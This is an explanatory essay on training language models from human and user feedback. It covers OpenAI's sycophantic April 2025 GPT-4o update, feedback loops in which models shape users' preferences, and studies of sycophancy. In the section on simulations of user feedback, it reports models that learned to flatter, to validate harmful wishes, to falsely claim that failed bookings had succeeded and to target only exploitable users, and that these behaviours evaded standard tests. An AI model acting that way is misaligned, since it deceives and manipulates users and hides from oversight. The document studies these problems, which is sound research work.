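Suppose raters value only correctness, and a confident tone makes them 60% sure that a wrong answer is correct. They score it 0.6, and ordinary training treats such answers as worth 0.6. A developer who models the raters' beliefs and knows they were only 60% sure can infer that they value a correct answer at 1 and a wrong one at 0. But the developer still has to check the facts before scoring this answer 0, because a model of the raters' beliefs doesn't show which answers are wrong.

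Lang and Forré show that feedback determines the true values if every possible feature vector λ(s) is a weighted sum of the beliefs ε(o) that raters form about those features. This condition fails if, for example, raters always believe that an answer is exactly as correct as it is polite. Their feedback then identifies only the combined value of correctness and politeness. The raters' beliefs lack overlap in this case, even if the responses themselves contain every combination of the two.

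A developer also has to find out what raters believe. Li and colleagues object that belief models specified by hand don't carry over to open-ended tasks. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large language model, assuming that a linear map can translate these into the features people use. They present this as preliminary and have not tested it on human feedback.

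## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and feedback loops after release

Each rater in Wen and colleagues' experiment judged one set of answers. Chatbot users often come back, and their reactions may help train the next version they use. If the chatbot has changed what they believe or like, their new reactions will pass that change on to the next model. ChatGPT's April 2025 update shows part of this loop.

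### What OpenAI reported

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began moving all users back to an earlier version, which took about a day.

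The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals OpenAI already used in reinforcement learning, which covered qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

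A small change in the weights can be enough to make a model favor flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest reply leads by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. If β is 0.1 and the reference model produces both replies equally often, the best policy under the first weights produces the honest reply about 55 times as often as the flattering one. Under the second weights, it produces the flattering reply about 7 times as often as the honest one.

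OpenAI observed the sycophancy and knows what it put into the update, but it only suspects what caused the problem. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had likely amplified the shift, but called this explanation an early assessment. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither of its two posts reports a test that removed the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings while keeping the other changes.

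The posts also leave it unclear how new the thumbs data were. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as part of how the company teaches its models, and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later post says the update added a reward signal based on these ratings. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

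*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later newspaper investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a more definite explanation. It reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But it also reports that the late-March version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, according to the chief executive. If the extra thumbs reward was added only in April, it can't explain the earlier sycophancy.

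Supervised fine-tuning may also have contributed to the sycophancy, since OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o included new training on example answers. In the open models that Yang and colleagues tested, this stage generally produced the largest single rise in social sycophancy, which includes validating users' feelings and avoiding direct criticism.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to different versions of a product, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that these users were more likely to return daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to its over-the-top validation. OpenAI released the update anyway because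 of the positive signals from users.

A well-run A/B test removes confounding between users and versions, so we have little reason to doubt that the update increased approval among the users who tried it. But the test measured a short-term effect on users' choices, which OpenAI treated as evidence of quality.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

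OpenAI has continued to train on some user signals. Its *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that decides which model answers each message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include when users switch models and how often they prefer a response. This feedback affects which model replies, but it doesn't necessarily change what any of the models has learned to write. *GPT-5.4 Thinking* lists information that users "provide or generate" among the training data, which could include ratings but doesn't establish that OpenAI used them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* also introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance with an October 2025 update.

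### Ratings that depend on earlier replies

Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan and sees two replies, one frank and one admiring. In January she would choose the frank reply. By April, after three months of using a chatbot that praises everything, she would choose the admiring one, even though the prompt and both replies are the same.

This breaks the consistency assumption, because the potential choice L(x; y, y′) no longer has a single value for each rater. A developer can repair the definition by adding the rater's history h, which gives L(x; y, y′, h). The ratings collected while model π_t is in use then tell us, at best, about

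E over histories h from π_t of [L(x; y, y′, h)].

This is the average choice of people who have been using π_t. People who use the next model will have different histories, so the average may no longer describe their choices.

Recording users' histories would help only partly. People who enjoy flattery may talk more to a flattering chatbot, so their history and their taste are confounded. Overlap also fails, because no user has three months of history with a model that hasn't been built yet. To measure the effect of history, a developer could randomly assign people to a frank or a flattering chatbot for several months, then ask both groups to judge the same pairs of replies. Comparing thumbs-up rates in an ordinary A/B test isn't enough, because the groups rate different replies, so a difference could come from the replies or from a change in the users.

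### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions alter what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. They also cite recommendations that shape people's preferences. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a repeated cycle in which developers optimise a model and its release then shifts the data.

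Write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a record z. Retraining on the latest data gives

θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises E over z from D(θ_t) of [ℓ(z; θ)].

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model, meaning that no other model has a lower loss on that data. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it would itself produce.

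Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In one version, the chance of heads is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin, and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.2, the stable model predicts heads with probability 62.5%, which is exactly right once the prediction has influenced the coin. The optimal model predicts 66.7%, although the true chance is then 63.3%. It still has the lower average loss because its stronger prediction makes the coin less random.

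"Optimal" here means only that the model predicts well. A reward model could lower its loss in the same way if using it made raters more predictable, whether or not that was good for them.

Getting the same model from repeated retraining also doesn't show that it has learned what users want. Such a model is stable, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality we can't refute with the data it induces. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and gives a case where methods that look for stable models converge on the worst model available.

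### A loop with numbers

We can apply the same idea to flattery. Let T_t be users' taste for flattery in round t, measured by how much it raises their ratings. Let F_t be how much the model flatters them. Suppose that

- F_t = m · T_(t−1), because developers train each model on the previous round's ratings
- T_t = b + k · F_t, because flattery adds to a base level of taste b

Combining these gives T_t = b + km · T_(t−1). The table starts from a base level of 1, before users have seen any flattery.

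| km | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 2.71 | 4.69 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | keeps growing |
| 1.2 | 2.20 | 3.64 | 9.93 | keeps growing |

If km is between 0 and 1, taste settles at b/(1 − km), the same formula as for the stable coin, with km in place of ε. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges when the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to the shape of the loss. For squared error, their condition here is km < 1.

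Once ratings have settled, the developer can't tell from them how much of users' taste for flattery the model created. Suppose that m = 1 and that ratings have settled with taste and flattery both at 2. The model could have created half of that taste (b = 1 and k = 0.5), or users could have liked flattery this much all along (b = 2 and k = 0). Both cases produce the same ratings, so collecting more of them wouldn't help. But if the developer removed the flattery, taste would fall to 1 in the first case and stay at 2 in the second.

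Records from earlier rounds would show whether users' average taste for flattery had risen, but not why. Suppose half of all users enjoy flattery and 90% of them return each month, while only 60% of the others do. After three months, those who enjoy flattery make up 77% of the remaining users, so the average has risen even though nobody's taste has changed. To tell this apart from a real change in taste, the developer has to track the same users over time.

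Real tastes can't grow forever. If people get tired of flattery, k could be negative. With km = −0.5, taste settles at two thirds of its base level. The developer controls m, mainly through the weight given to user ratings. Halving m when km is 0.9 lowers the final taste from 10 to 1.8.

### Evidence that flattery changes users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two randomised experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict in which most people had judged the protagonist to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either affirmed the protagonist's actions or agreed with the majority, and answered questions from the protagonist's point of view. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers made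 the chatbot sycophantic for some participants and not for others, and checked that the sycophantic version affirmed users about as often as commercial models did.

The table shows the difference that sycophancy made. The first two rows are in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Written scenario | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
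| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. All of these ratings came from people, and random assignment rules out that those who like flattery had chosen the flattering model.

Besides containing more praise, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may be part of why participants became less willing to make amends. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of a whole style of advice, not of flattery alone.

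These results support two parts of the loop. Sycophantic replies earn better ratings, so training on ratings will tend to favour them. They also change what users believe, which could affect later ratings. Someone who has become convinced that a quarrel was their sister's fault may judge the next reply less accurate if it takes the sister's side. But participants rated the model they had just read or talked to, and the reported results don't include a test of whether the experience made them like flattery more in a new conversation, which is what k measures.

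Users' reactions to changes in ChatGPT suggest that a model may shape their preferences, but this evidence is harder to interpret. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. GPT-4o may have given those users a taste for warmth, or it may have attracted people who already had one.

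The same report describes a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. We can't tell from this which came first, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more.

### Simulations of training on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how repeated training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings changes a model. They used language models instead of real users to hold the conversations and rate the replies. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on those ratings with KTO, then repeated the process with the updated model. The conversations covered personal problems, booking travel, risky decisions and politics.

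The simulated users were easy to exploit by design. Some, for example, rewarded the model for validating harmful wishes, and others couldn't see whether a booking had gone through. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also learned harmful behaviour.

In another test, only 2% of the users in the personal conversations were exploitable. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved badly only with them. This would barely show up in average ratings. If harmful replies raised approval among that 2% from 20% to 90%, overall approval would rise by just 1.4 points. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the bad behaviour either.

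Ordinary raters are somewhat harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, while a user's messages can reveal a great deal about that user.

The researchers tried two main remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often worked better. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

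This is good evidence that training can find and exploit a weakness in the ratings. It is weaker evidence about how often that would happen with real people, since the researchers chose the weaknesses. The experiments also leave out most of the longer feedback loop. In one task, the model's advice could affect how a simulated user felt and rated the model later in the same conversation, a set-up the researchers call unrealistic. But each new round used the same kind of simulated users, so earlier models could not change users' tastes.

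The GPT-4o update and these experiments don't show a released model changing people's later preferences and those changed preferences then being used to train its successor. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, too soon to study such an effect. To observe it, a company would need ratings from the same users over several versions, preferably with some users randomly assigned to a less flattering version.

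### If preferences have no fixed target

Even with a perfect record of how people's preferences change, a developer might not know what to train for. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning by giving the person a changeable state θ, which includes their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The reward for an action, R_θ, depends on this state, which the AI's actions can change.

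In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. He rates being shown one at −100 before he believes them and at +100 afterward. If the system maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them, then over three or more steps it does best by converting him. No policy is best by the standards of both the original Bob, who would never want this, and the converted Bob, who always would. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous.

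More data wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because the example already assumes that we know both of Bob's reward functions and how he moves between them. We still have to decide which of the two reward functions should count, and we can't derive that from the numbers. The same numbers might describe a reluctant pupil who comes to love mathematics, and many people would approve of that influence.

The paper compares eight possible objectives:

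| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each moment | Can reward changing the person early on |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the AI changed them |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences, or satisfy an ambition that makes them miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop better, and can still reward influence |
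| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Still allows clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | Often allows only inaction |

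Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles the final-reward objective, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Collecting new ratings doesn't necessarily help, because once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he will tell the developer he wants more of them. This is another case of the stable model, in which new ratings favor what the system already does.

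Their analysis also raises doubts about whether OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period can reveal the harm done by clickbait, which pleases people at first and later loses their trust. But it also gives a system more time to raise its ratings by changing people. The paper proves this for a simple case in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the changed person can give higher average ratings than the original person ever would, a system that maximises ratings over a long enough period will bring about the change. A flattering chatbot whose users grow to love flattery could therefore score very well on long-term satisfaction.

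One reply to the argument is that people already help friends, pupils and patients whose preferences are changing, and usually do so acceptably without a theory of which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues make this point themselves and hope that AI systems could reach similarly acceptable compromises. This is a reason to think the problem is manageable, but it doesn't settle which ratings a developer should train on.

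A developer could also ask people how they want to be influenced. Someone might enjoy flattery but still prefer not to become dependent on it. The paper's mathematics can express such wishes only indirectly, and the paper suggests extending it so that people can evaluate changes in their own preferences. An AI system could influence those wishes too, so it matters whether the developer asks people before or after they have used the system.

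The argument is also weaker where quality doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Users' preferences don't change whether a program passes its tests or who is president of South Africa, so the developer can check replies on such questions against something the model's earlier output hasn't changed. There is no such check for advice about a quarrel with a friend, so the developer has to decide which of the user's judgements to trust.
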